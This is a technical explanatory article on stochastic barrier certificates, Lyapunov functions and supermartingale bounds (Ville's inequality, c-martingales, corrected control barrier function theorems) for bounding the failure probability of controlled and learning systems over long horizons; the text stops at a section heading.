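# Stochastic barrier certificates and Lyapunov methods for certifying learning agents over long horizons

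## What do Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and supermartingales guarantee?

Lyapunov functions and stochastic barrier certificates come from control theory, the engineering of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, robots and power grids. Both assign a number to every state of a system. If that number behaves in the right way over a single step from every state, this proves something about the system's whole future, for example that it will settle down, or that the probability of it ever entering a dangerous state is at most 1%. Such a function is called a certificate. Engineers have used certificates for systems with random disturbances since the 1960s, and since about 2020 researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as certificates for learning agents.

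A certificate is useful over long horizons because small risks at each step accumulate. Suppose that an agent runs an independent risk of one in a million of failing at each step. It survives a million steps with probability (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 37%, and ten million steps with probability 0.005%. Lowering the risk per step only delays failure. At one in a billion, the agent's chance of surviving a billion steps is again about 37%. To hold the total risk to 1% over a billion steps, the designers would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in a hundred billion, and no practical amount of testing could confirm such a low risk. For this reason, a participant in a 2013 discussion of self-modifying AI proposed supermartingales, random processes whose expected next value never exceeds the present one, as a way to get lasting guarantees.

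### States, policies and noise

The *state* of a system, written x, is everything about the agent and its surroundings that bears on what happens next: for a drone, perhaps its position, its speed and the charge in its battery. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. *Noise*, written w, is the part of the world that chance decides, such as gusts of wind. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, put these together in one line:

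xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ)

Here f is the dynamics, which maps a state, an action and a noise term to the next state. The noise at each step is an independent draw from the same distribution. With the policy fixed, the environment and policy together form the *closed-loop system*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. This also covers an agent with memory, provided that the memory is counted as part of the state.

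The *unsafe set* contains the states we count as failure. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the guarantee should hold, and it may be unlimited. The safety question is how likely the system, starting from x₀, is to enter the unsafe set within the horizon.

Certificates do not require following the system forward, either by simulating it or by computing every state it could reach. Simulation covers only finitely many runs, and a system with continuous states has infinitely many. Computing every reachable state is generally intractable, as Prajna (2005) observes in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*.

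### From all future times to one step

The oldest kind of certificate, the *Lyapunov function*, applies to systems without noise. It is a function V that is never negative and falls along every trajectory. The usual example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, writes the condition as V(f(x)) − V(x) = −k(x), where k(x) ≥ 0 is the drop in V at state x.

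If a system halves its state x at every step and V(x) = x², each step reduces V from x² to x²/4, a drop of k(x) = 3x²/4. The rest of the argument doesn't require knowing the path. V starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the drops over the whole future add up to at most V(x₀), which is possible only if they shrink to zero. If k is continuous and the path stays bounded, the state must therefore approach the set where k(x) = 0, which here is the single point x = 0. Kushner calls the check on V a "purely local calculation", but its results are global.

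Settling down is often more than a safety engineer needs, and it can also be the wrong thing, since a system may pass through a wall on its way to rest. Prajna's *barrier certificate* deals with avoidance directly. For a system without noise it is a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B never rises along a trajectory.

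If a trajectory ran from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero, but B cannot increase along a trajectory. The level B = 0 therefore separates the trajectories from the unsafe states. Any B with these properties is enough, so the engineer does not need to find the exact set of reachable states, or even the smallest region that the system cannot leave.

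One of Prajna's examples shows why this is useful over an unlimited horizon. A barrier certificate of degree four proves that a two-variable system is safe for all time. Computing the system's behavior forward for a finite time cannot establish this exactly, because the starting region contains an unstable equilibrium, and trajectories that begin near it can stay there arbitrarily long before moving away.

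With noise, "never rises" asks too much. In most systems nothing puts a hard limit on the random input, and a worst-case analysis then ends in the verdict "unsafe" almost regardless of how unlikely the failure is. The *stochastic barrier certificate* weakens the requirement from every outcome to the average outcome. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, state it for systems that move in steps. In their definition B must satisfy:

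- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- E[B(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ B(x) at every safe state.

Here E[· | xₖ = x] is the average over the noise in one step from x. The last line is called the *expected-decrease condition*, though it also allows B to stay the same on average. These properties imply that a system started at x₀ enters the unsafe set with probability at most B(x₀) over an unlimited horizon.

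The constant function B = 1 satisfies every listed condition, but the bound it yields is 100%. A stochastic barrier certificate therefore always exists, and a lower value at the starting state gives a tighter bound. The best possible certificate is p(x), the true probability of ever failing from state x. It is never negative, equals 1 on the unsafe set, and at each safe state equals its own average one step later. No valid certificate is lower than p at any state. In principle, then, every true bound of this kind has a certificate that proves it. If an engineer can't find one for a true bound, the reason is that searching among functions is hard. The engineer can't simply use p, because knowing p would mean having already solved the problem.

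### Ville's inequality and the proof of the bound

The proof uses a theorem about *supermartingales*. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its present value. Kushner compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game.

If a nonnegative random quantity has average m, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it is at least a by m/a, because if such outcomes were any likelier, they alone would push the average above m. *Ville's inequality* extends this from one moment to all of time: the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at m *ever* reaches a is at most m/a. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) remark in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* that covering all times does not loosen the bound, which is the same as in Markov's inequality.

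Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities*, call the proof simple, and it is. Let a gambler start with m and resolve to stop playing as soon as the fortune reaches a. This resolution does not make the game favourable. At each step the stopped fortune either moves as it did before, in which case it is not expected to rise, or stays put. After N steps its average is therefore at most m. Now look only at the runs in which the gambler reached a within those N steps. In each of them the stopped fortune stands at a or more, so together they contribute at least a × P(reached a by step N) to the average. The other runs contribute nothing negative. Hence

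a × P(reached a by step N) ≤ m.

The right-hand side does not depend on N. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating the probabilities of rare events, writes out the remaining step. As N grows, the probability of reaching level a by step N rises towards the probability of ever reaching it. The first probability is at most m/a for every N, so the limit is also at most m/a.

To apply this to a barrier certificate, freeze the system at its first failure. The frozen system follows the real one until it enters the unsafe set and then stays where it is for ever. It fails exactly when the real system fails, so freezing changes nothing about the probability in question. It is necessary all the same, because the expected-decrease condition covers only safe states, and B could do anything after a crash. Along the frozen system, B is never negative. Before failure it is not expected to rise, and after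 failure it does not move. It is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at B(x₀), and a failure carries it to 1 or above. Ville's inequality with m = B(x₀) and a = 1 gives

P(the system ever fails) ≤ B(x₀).

Steinhardt and Tedrake give a slightly shorter proof of the finite-horizon version in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. They stop the process at failure and apply Markov's inequality once, at the final step.

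Definitions of failure differ, which changes what the bound means. Cao, Wu and colleagues count any exit from the safe set as a failure. Prajna's stochastic theorem works inside a bounded region and stops the process when it leaves that region, so it bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set before leaving. The guarantee does not cover a system that leaves the region and later reaches the unsafe set.

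Ville's inequality is exact in the worst case, which Koolen and colleagues show is a process that makes one all-or-nothing attempt. An example is a gambler with fortune m who stakes everything on a single fair bet that pays a, wins with probability m/a and is otherwise ruined. When a process can jump past the threshold, the true probability is lower than m/a, so the bound is loose. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this looseness as minor in most practical cases. A badly chosen B loosens the bound more than these jumps do.

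### A walker on an unbounded line

A walker starts at height 0 on a line with no bottom. At each step it moves up 1 with probability 0.4 or down 1 with probability 0.6, and it fails if it reaches height 20. These probabilities already combine the effects of the walker's policy and the environment.

The walker can fail from its starting position. It could take twenty upward steps in a row, which has probability 0.4^20, about one in 91 million, or reach the same height by any of infinitely many longer routes. A worst-case analysis would therefore classify the walker as unsafe, because the result depends only on whether failure is possible.

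Try a certificate of the form B(x) = r^(x−20) for some number r of at least 1. It is positive everywhere and equals 1 at height 20, so only the expected-decrease condition remains. One step from height x gives the average

0.4 × r^(x+1−20) + 0.6 × r^(x−1−20) = r^(x−20) × (0.4r + 0.6/r).

The condition holds when the bracket is at most 1. It equals 1 for exactly two values, r = 1 and r = 1.5. The value r = 1 is the useless constant certificate. With r = 1.5 the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4, and B(x) = 1.5^(x−20) stays exactly level on average, which makes it a *martingale*, the borderline case of a supermartingale. The chance of ever failing from height 0 is therefore at most

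B(0) = 1.5^(−20) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

That is about one in 3,300, and it holds for any number of steps, including infinitely many. The same formula covers every other starting height, giving 1.7% from 10, 13% from 15 and 67% from 19.

Here the bound is exact. The walker sinks by 0.2 per step on average, so in a run that never fails, its height falls without limit and B tends to 0. In a run that fails, B ends at exactly 1, because the walker cannot jump over height 20. The average of B stays at B(0) throughout, so B(0) must equal the probability of failure.

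Other choices of r show how the quality of a guarantee depends on the certificate. With r = 1.2, the bracket is 0.98, so the certificate is valid, but it only proves that the failure probability is at most 2.6%, nearly ninety times the true value. With r = 1.6, the bracket is 1.015 and the proof fails. Kushner describes the same pattern in a control loop whose state is sampled at random times. A Lyapunov function that grows faster gives a better bound, but if it grows too fast, its average rises and it is no longer a Lyapunov function. He advises tailoring the function to the system.

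Exact solutions like this one are rare, but a certificate does not need them. Henzinger and colleagues use a walk that moves at each step by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1 and stops permanently if it crosses 100. For B(x) = e^(1.54(x−100)), one step multiplies the average value of B by 0.9997, so B is a valid certificate against crossing 100. Starting from height 3, the bound on the probability of crossing is below 10^(−64). The bound is no longer exact, because the walk can overshoot 100 and B falls slightly on average, but it is so small that this hardly matters.

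The same idea applies to systems that move continuously. For a single variable with average drift f and noise of strength g, Prajna's condition is B′f + ½g²B″ ≤ 0, where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of B. The left side is the expected rate of change of B. Without noise, the second term disappears and leaves the ordinary rate of change along the trajectory, so the deterministic condition is a special case of the stochastic one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Lyapunov stochastic function* draws the same parallel. Where B curves upwards, as functions that rise steeply towards the unsafe region tend to, noise raises the expected value of B, and the drift must lower B enough to offset this. A continuous walker with the same drift and spread as the stepping one fails with probability 0.024% instead of 0.030%. The difference is small here, but Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025),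 in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, warn that a certificate for a discretised system gives no formal guarantee about the continuous original.

Most agents must reach a goal as well as avoid failure, and guaranteeing that they reach it requires a stronger condition. Kushner shows that if the expected value of V drops by at least ε per step everywhere outside some set, then from state x the system returns to that set in at most V(x)/ε steps on average. The walker's height drops by 0.2 per step on average, so from height 10 it needs at most 50 steps on average to reach 0 or fail. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to combine such a function with a barrier. The barrier limits the probability of failure, and the steady drop rules out wandering among safe states forever, so the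 probability of arriving safely is at least one minus the barrier's bound on failure. For the walker at height 10, that probability is at least 98.2%.

### Why the failures do not add up

The standard way to bound a risk over many steps is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds however the events are related, but over a long horizon the sum usually exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

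The walker's greatest risk of failing on the next step is 0.4, at height 19. A union bound that assumes this worst case at every step exceeds 100% at the third step. Adding up the exact probabilities of standing at height 20 at each time gives a tighter bound of 0.15%. This is still five times the true probability of failure, because an unstopped walker that reaches height 20 visits it five times on average and the sum counts every visit. Computing the sum also requires the walker's full distribution at every future time, which nobody has for a complicated system.

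The certificate instead uses a single number, the walker's total future risk, which is 0.030% at height 0. A step up, with probability 0.4, raises it to 0.045%, and a step down, with probability 0.6, lowers it to 0.020%, so the average after the step is still 0.030%. Each step redistributes risk among the possible futures without adding to the total. Because this holds at every step, the average over all possible futures is still 0.030% after a million steps.

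These certificates do not change how independent risks accumulate over time. Suppose that every safe state has a chance of at least ε of failing on the next step, and let b be the lowest value that a certificate B takes on the safe states. The average of B after one step is then at least ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × b. The expected-decrease condition requires b to be at least that large, which gives b ≥ 1. Every certificate for such a system is therefore useless, because it bounds the probability of failure only by 1 or more, and the system does eventually fail. A nontrivial certificate can exist only if the system tends to move away from danger as it survives, like the walker, who at height −100 cannot fail within the next 119 steps. Many physical systems lack this property. Cao, Wang and colleagues note that with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe region, almost every trajectory eventually leaves the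 region.

Koolen and colleagues make this point precise in terms of betting. A gambler whose wealth can never fall below zero effectively gets one attempt at reaching the threshold. If the floor drops a little at each step, or equivalently the gambler keeps receiving small subsidies, the worst-case gambler stakes each subsidy on a new independent attempt, and the chances of success accumulate again. The proof relies on the fixed floor as much as on the unfavourable odds.

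### Origins

Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions in 1892 to study the stability of motion without solving its equations. Ville's theorem came out of work on the foundations of probability in 1939. As Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount, Ville proved that an event has probability zero exactly when there is a betting strategy that would make a gambler's wealth infinite if the event happened.

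In the 1960s, Bucy, in *Stability and positive supermartingales* (1965), and Kushner, in several works, brought supermartingales into stability theory. Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* already contains most of the modern method, including a function V whose expected value does not rise, a process that stops on leaving a region, and the bound V(x)/λ on the probability that V reaches λ before the process stops. Kushner concedes in the same report that choosing a suitable V is no easier with noise than without. Decades later, Steinhardt and Tedrake named the lack of a general algorithm for finding good supermartingales as the drawback of Kushner's work.

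From 2004 onwards, Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas turned the search for a barrier certificate for polynomial systems into a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. In his thesis, Prajna calls the result the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe set. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) then presented the deterministic and stochastic versions as one method in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Later researchers turned to neural certificates largely because systems that contain neural networks are not polynomial.

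### What every certificate presupposes

Henzinger and colleagues describe supermartingale certificates as "locally checkable correctness proofs". All versions of the method share four premises.

**A model of the dynamics.** The expected-decrease condition takes an average under an assumed law of motion and an assumed distribution of noise. If the walker actually moves up with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, the bracket for r = 1.5 becomes 1.04 and the certificate is invalid. The true chance of ever failing is then 1.8%, sixty times the certified 0.03%, and at a probability of 0.5 failure is certain. Nothing in the certificate reveals the error. Cao, Wu and colleagues give the example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes after engineers have trained the barrier in simulation.

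**A fixed policy.** Neustroev and colleagues fix the policy before defining the system they verify. The probabilities of the next state depend on what the agent does, so a new policy creates a new closed-loop system. A function whose average never rose under the old policy may rise on average under the new one. A fixed policy is therefore the premise most obviously at risk when an agent keeps learning.

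**The unsafe set must be defined.** The bound covers only entry into this set, not harm outside it. The definition must also be in terms of the state. If a delivery robot's state records only positions and speeds, then "damages the customer's trust" is not a set of states, and no function of those states can certify that the robot will avoid it.

**The condition must hold at every relevant state.** Kushner points out that the argument still works if the condition holds only where V is below the chosen level, because the proof stops the process once V reaches that level. For a barrier certificate, the relevant states are therefore the safe states with B(x) < 1. In a continuous system there are infinitely many of these, so checking a million individual states does not prove that the condition holds at the points in between.

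Prajna gives a small example of how checking too few places can mislead. A point moves right along a line at constant speed. It starts at −1 or further left, and everything from 1 onwards is unsafe, so it always reaches the unsafe region. Take B(x) = x³, which is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Suppose we check the rate of change of B only on the boundary where B = 0, which is at x = 0. The curve x³ is flat there, so the rate of change is zero and the check wrongly succeeds.

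## What happens over long horizons when the noise never stops?

The walker in the previous section could survive forever because its line had no bottom. The longer it lasted, the further it sank below height 20, so its total risk was only 0.03%. Few machines keep moving away from danger like this. A controller returns a drone to its hovering point and holds it there while the wind keeps blowing, so after an hour of safe flight the drone is no further from danger than before. We can model this by adding a floor at height 0, where the walker still moves up with probability 0.4 but stays put with probability 0.6 instead of moving down.

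This walker is certain to fail eventually. From any position, a run of at most twenty upward steps takes it to height 20. The probability of such a run is at least one in 91 million, and over an unlimited horizon the walker has unlimited opportunities to make one.

Therefore, no certificate can give a useful bound for all time, and the expected-decrease condition shows why. At the floor, the condition is 0.6B(0) + 0.4B(1) ≤ B(0), so B(1) ≤ B(0). At height 1, it is 0.6B(0) + 0.4B(2) ≤ B(1), and since B(0) ≥ B(1), it follows that B(2) ≤ B(1). Repeating this step up to height 20 gives B(0) ≥ B(20) ≥ 1, so the bound is 100%.

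Steinhardt and Tedrake state that, for smooth systems, no nonconstant supermartingale exists unless the noise vanishes near the resting point. This is because B must reach its minimum somewhere in the region where the system settles. From that state, noise can only raise B or leave it unchanged, so B rises on average unless it is constant over every state the noise can reach.

*Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the noise is also unbounded, a system cannot stay safe indefinitely in any bounded region. Suppose the next state is f(x) plus Gaussian noise, and the system should stay within distance R of the origin. We can assume f(x) is within R too, since otherwise the system would leave even without noise. Any disturbance larger than 2R then pushes the system outside. Gaussian noise exceeds 2R with some fixed probability ε at every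 step, so the chance of lasting K steps is at most (1 − ε)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows.

Even the best control may not keep a system safe. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the safe region is the interval from −1 to 1. At each step, the controller can place the system anywhere, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 then displaces it. The best policy is to aim for the centre, but the system still has a more than 30% chance of leaving the safe region at every step.

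Over an unlimited horizon, it may still be possible to prove *recurrence*, meaning that the system keeps returning to some bounded region with probability 1. But a recurrent system can crash between visits. A safety guarantee has to be limited to a specified number of steps.

### A charge for every step

The *c-martingale* relaxes the expected-decrease condition by a fixed allowance. From any safe state, the expected value of B may rise by at most c in one step:

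E[B(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ B(x) + c.

The allowance may differ from step to step, in which case we write cₖ for the allowance at step k. If B is never negative and is at least L at every unsafe state, then Steinhardt and Tedrake's theorem says that

P(failure within N steps) ≤ (B(x₀) + c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) / L, where n = N.

To prove this, we freeze the system at its first failure, as before. The average of B starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most cₖ at step k, so after N steps it is at most B(x₀) plus the sum of the cₖ. Every failed run is frozen with B at L or more, so by Markov's inequality the share of failed runs is at most this average divided by L. The sum can also include one-off rises, such as those caused by a change of policy.

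For the walker with a floor, keep the old certificate B(x) = 1.5^(x−20). Above the floor it stays level on average, as it did before. At the floor its average after one step is

0.6 × B(0) + 0.4 × 1.5 × B(0) = 1.2 × B(0),

a rise of 0.2 × 1.5^(−20), so c is about 0.00006. With L = 1, the bound after N steps is 0.0003 + 0.00006N. It passes 1% after about 160 steps. After about 16,600 steps it reaches 100% and says nothing.

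The floor weakens the guarantee from a failure probability of at most 0.03% forever to at most 1% over 160 steps. If the designers can raise the unsafe height from 20 to 40, c falls to about 0.00000002 and the bound stays below 1% for some 550,000 steps, more than 3,000 times as long. Failure is still certain eventually, but for a system with a steady pull towards safety, the time until failure grows exponentially with the distance to the unsafe height.

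### Kushner's exponential form

A bound that rises in a straight line must eventually exceed 100%, although no probability does. Steinhardt and Tedrake acknowledge that Kushner had already derived a version with the correct long-run shape, in which the probability of survival decays exponentially. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, set out both forms for systems in continuous time. If the expected rate of change of B is at most β everywhere, the failure probability by time T is at most B(x₀) + βT. If it is at most −αB + β, with β no larger than α, the failure probability is at most

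1 − (1 − B(x₀)) e^(−βT).

The second condition depends on the state, allowing B to rise where it is low but not where it is close to 1.

The discrete-time version is easy to prove. If the expected increase in B from each safe state x is at most β(1 − B(x)), then the margin, 1 − B(x), loses on average at most a fraction β of its value per step. We count the margin as 0 from the moment of failure. Since it is at most 1 while the system is safe, its expected value after N steps is at most the probability of surviving those steps. The survival probability is therefore at least (1 − B(x₀))(1 − β)^N.

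For the walker, β almost exactly equals c. The table compares the two bounds with the actual probability of failure from height 0.

| Steps | Linear bound | Exponential bound | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 45% | 18% |
| 16,600 | 99.9% | 63% | 28% |
| 100,000 | over 100% | 99.8% | 87% |

The two forms give practically the same bound at the risk levels that matter for safety. The exponential form is clearly better only at horizons where both bounds are already far above 1%. For a designer who wants a risk of 1% or less, the size of the allowance matters far more than the choice of form.

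### A pendulum and a rimless wheel

Steinhardt and Tedrake tested their method on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright. Random disturbances push its angle and speed 100 times a second, and a tilt of more than 30 degrees counts as failure. The horizon is one hour, or 360,000 steps. Their barrier is an exponential of a quadratic function of the state, shifted so it equals 0 at the balance point.

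With the published parameters, the barrier has to reach about 31 million before the pendulum can tip too far, and the noise raises it by at most about 0.026 per step on average. Over an hour this adds up to roughly 9,300, or 0.03% of 31 million. At the same rate, the bound on the probability of tipping too far would stay below 100% for more than four months if the pendulum starts at rest.

The verified failure probability was below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large set of starting states, but an estimate for a linearised version of the pendulum put the true figure near 1 in 10 billion. By that estimate, the bound is millions of times too high. Steinhardt and Tedrake prefer to compare the sets of starting states from which the pendulum is reasonably safe, and the verified set is not much smaller than the actual one. This is a fair defence of the bound for deciding where the robot may operate,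 but it helps less for certifying how long the robot will last, because overestimating the failure probability shortens the certified lifetime by the same factor.

The second test uses a rimless wheel, a hub with spokes that rolls down a slope as one spoke after another strikes the ground. Researchers use it as a simple model of walking. The slope varies randomly around 8 degrees from one impact to the next, and the wheel fails when it comes to a stop. Earlier work had computed the mean time to failure as 643,600 impacts by dividing the states into a fine grid. The barrier method certified that the wheel has at most a 50% chance of stopping within 12,647 impacts.

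These two numbers measure different things, since one is a mean and the other a 50% point. If the wheel fails at a roughly constant rate, half of all runs would end by about 446,000 impacts, so the certified figure is about 35 times too low. The certificate also applies only to an approximate model of the wheel, because Steinhardt and Tedrake replaced the true noise with a Gaussian. When they kept the true noise, by treating the slope as part of the state, the certified figure dropped to 50 impacts. A crude calculation based on the shallowest slope that keeps the wheel rolling gave a better bound, a mean time to failure of at least 313 impacts.

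### What makes the bounds loose

Much of the slack in the walker's bound comes from using a constant c. The certificate rises only at the floor, where the walker spends about a third of its time, but the bound counts that rise at every step. A better choice of B spreads the rise evenly. Let g(x) be the mean number of steps to failure from height x, which is about 49,800 from the floor, and let B(x) = 1 − g(x)/g(0). At each step g falls by one on average, so B rises by exactly 1/g(0) on average from every state. The new bound passes 1% after about 500 steps instead of 160.

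No constant allowance can do much better than this. B must rise from B(x₀) to at least 1 by the time of failure, and it rises by at most c per step on average. For any choice of B, the linear bound therefore reaches 100% no later than the mean time to failure.

The shape of B also matters, but the evidence conflicts on which shape is better. Steinhardt and Tedrake argue that exponential barriers give stronger guarantees than polynomial ones. Santoyo and colleagues report tighter bounds in practice with polynomials, but they also let the permitted rise depend on the state, so their result does not isolate the effect of the shape.

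Another source of slack is that Markov's and Ville's inequalities use only averages, so they allow for an all-or-nothing gamble even if the real system moves in small steps. Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with *Freedman's inequality*, which also takes into account the variance of each step and the largest possible surprise in the dangerous direction. They work with a safety margin h, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, which is positive while the system is safe. If h is not expected to fall, if no step takes it more than δ below its expected value, and if the variance of each step is at most σ², the probability of failure within K steps is at most

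(ξ² / (λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) × e^λ, with λ = h(x₀)/δ and ξ² = σ²K/δ².

If a margin starts at 8 and can never exceed 10, with δ = 1 and σ = 0.2, Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability at 1 − 8/10, or 20%, over any horizon. Freedman's inequality gives a bound of 0.6% over 100 steps, but this rises to 92% over 10,000 steps because the variance keeps accumulating. Extra information about the noise therefore helps most over moderate horizons.

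In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) avoid searching for a barrier tailored to the unsafe set, which they consider the main weakness of the barrier method. They bound how far the noisy system can stray from a noise-free copy of itself, shrink the safe region by that distance and then check only the noise-free copy. This bound grows with log(1/δ), where δ is now the permitted failure probability, so tightening δ from 1% to one in a million multiplies the bound by about 3. Applying Markov's inequality to the average squared deviation, as some earlier methods did, would multiply it by 100.

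### A condition that looked sufficient

All these bounds hold only for a finite time, so a theorem that guaranteed safety forever under persistent noise would be very valuable. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) stated such a theorem and appeared in a journal the following year.

A *control barrier function* is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The controller may choose only actions that keep h from falling too fast. Without noise, the condition dh/dt ≥ −h is enough. The allowed rate of fall shrinks with h, so h stays at or above h(x₀)e^(−t) and never reaches zero. For systems with noise, Clark applied the same condition to the expected rate of change of h and concluded that the system stays safe for all time with probability 1. A function h that meets this condition is called a stochastic zero control barrier function.

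*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the conclusion is false, using Brownian motion as a counterexample. (This is the same Clark.) Brownian motion is the continuous version of a walk that is equally likely to go up or down. Let the safe region be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h at every safe state, so the condition holds there. Yet a Brownian motion that starts at 1 falls below zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, within a hundred units with probability 92%, and eventually with certainty.

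The average of h stays at 1 in this example because the surviving runs keep climbing, which makes up for the runs that have crossed zero. An upper limit on h would restrict this compensation. If h could never exceed M, Kushner's exponential form would give an upper bound of 1 − (h(x₀)/M)e^(−T) on the probability of failure by time T. This bound is valid for any finite T, but it weakens quickly as T grows.

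The flawed proof used induction over the successive times at which h crosses a chosen level, showing that if a certain inequality holds at one crossing, it still holds at the next. This covers all times only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any time interval that follows, however short, so the induction never gets past that moment. At least five later papers had relied on the theorem by the time of the correction.

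So and colleagues also repaired it. Clark's paper contained a second kind of function, the *reciprocal* control barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region. Its proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found another proof, and safety with probability 1 does hold. Applied to 1/h, the result gives a corrected condition for h itself:

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² a(h).

Here μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ² is the strength of the noise acting on it, and a is any increasing function with a(0) = 0. Because of the new term σ²/h, the force the controller must push back with grows without limit as h approaches zero with the noise still present.

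A push that becomes infinite at the edge can still fail to keep the system from reaching it. For example, So and colleagues consider a push for which μ/σ² equals γ/h^p. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not fade, the system still reaches the edge with positive probability. If p is greater than 1, or equals 1 with γ at least ½, the system never reaches it. No motor supplies unlimited force, so for real machines the corrected theorem applies only where the noise fades out near the edge. Otherwise, only the finite-horizon bounds apply.

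### The function and the process

Clark's condition on h was easy to check, and the example satisfies it, but Clark drew the wrong conclusion about how h behaves along a random path. Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, argues that practitioners often blur the distinction between the condition and the behavior along a path. The certificate is a function on states, but Ville's inequality applies only to a process over time. According to Neustroev, soundness depends on the step from the function to the process.

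The process depends on the dynamics, what is known at each time, and when to stop, as well as on the function V. If V certifies that the system reaches a target safely, the conditions on V no longer apply once the system arrives, so the proof must freeze the path both there and at failure. For failure, one may stop when the system enters the unsafe set, or earlier, when V first reaches the level that the unsafe states have. Both rules give valid supermartingales from the same function.

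For a c-martingale, subtracting the allowed increase of c per step gives V(xₖ) − ck, a process that is not expected to rise. Ville's inequality also requires the process to be nonnegative, but V(xₖ) − ck can fall below any fixed value as k grows. Applying the inequality anyway would give an invalid bound that does not depend on time. Over N steps, adding the constant cN solves the problem, because V(xₖ) + c(N − k) is never negative. The corrected process starts at V(x₀) + cN, so Ville's inequality gives the linear bound again. Culbertson and colleagues use the same method, with an additional rescaling, for systems that are pulled back towards rest in proportion to V.

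### Long-term probability in a one-step condition

A controller has to choose its next action in milliseconds, so it needs a safety condition it can check immediately. Commonly used conditions restrict how the state changes from moment to moment, but small risks still accumulate over time. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) instead restrict how the long-term probability of safety changes from moment to moment.

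Let F(x) be the probability of staying safe for the next H units of time from state x, for instance if an existing controller were to run throughout. With ε as the tolerated risk, the controller may take only actions that satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε)),

where α is a positive constant. While F is comfortably above 1 − ε, it may fall. At 1 − ε it may no longer fall on average, and below that it must recover. The condition is "myopic" because it concerns only the next instant, but F carries information about the whole window ahead. If F starts above 1 − ε and a permitted action is always available, the expected value of F stays at or above 1 − ε at all later times.

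Wang and colleagues compared this condition with three other one-step conditions, including the expected-rate condition from Clark's work. They made the controller take the riskiest action each condition allowed, with H = 10 and ε = 0.1. Their condition kept the expected safety probability near 0.9, while the probability fell under the other three. They then added a trap, a zone just inside the safe region where the controls stop working and the system drifts out. With the trap, the expected safety probability ended at 0 under the other three conditions and held at about 0.8 under theirs, still short of 0.9. The theorem assumes that the controller can always satisfy the condition, but inside the trap no action has any effect.

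With a window of constant length, the guarantee is that at any given time the next H units will be safe with a probability of at least 90%. This is also weaker than a 90% chance of staying safe forever. A system with an independent 10% chance of failing in each window would meet the guarantee indefinitely, but it would have only a 0.003% chance of getting through a hundred windows in a row.

The main difficulty is computing F, which is as hard as computing the ideal certificate p. Wang and colleagues compute it in advance, either by simulating 10,000 trajectories for each estimate or by using approximate dynamic programming to work backwards from the end of the window. The controller also needs the slope and curvature of F, and small sampling errors in F can produce large errors in both. The theorem assumes F is exact, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimates. The control experiments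 have a single state variable, for which a hundred estimates might be enough. With six variables and a hundred grid points for each, a table of F would need a trillion estimates.

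## How can a certificate be computed or trained?

The safety probability F in the last method takes a lot of computation because the theorem requires its exact value. A certificate only has to satisfy inequalities, and many functions may do so. For example, if two variables decay independently, with dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, then ax² + by² is a Lyapunov function for any positive a and b. It is difficult to find a suitable function for a given system and then prove that it satisfies the inequalities at every state.

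### Energy functions written by hand

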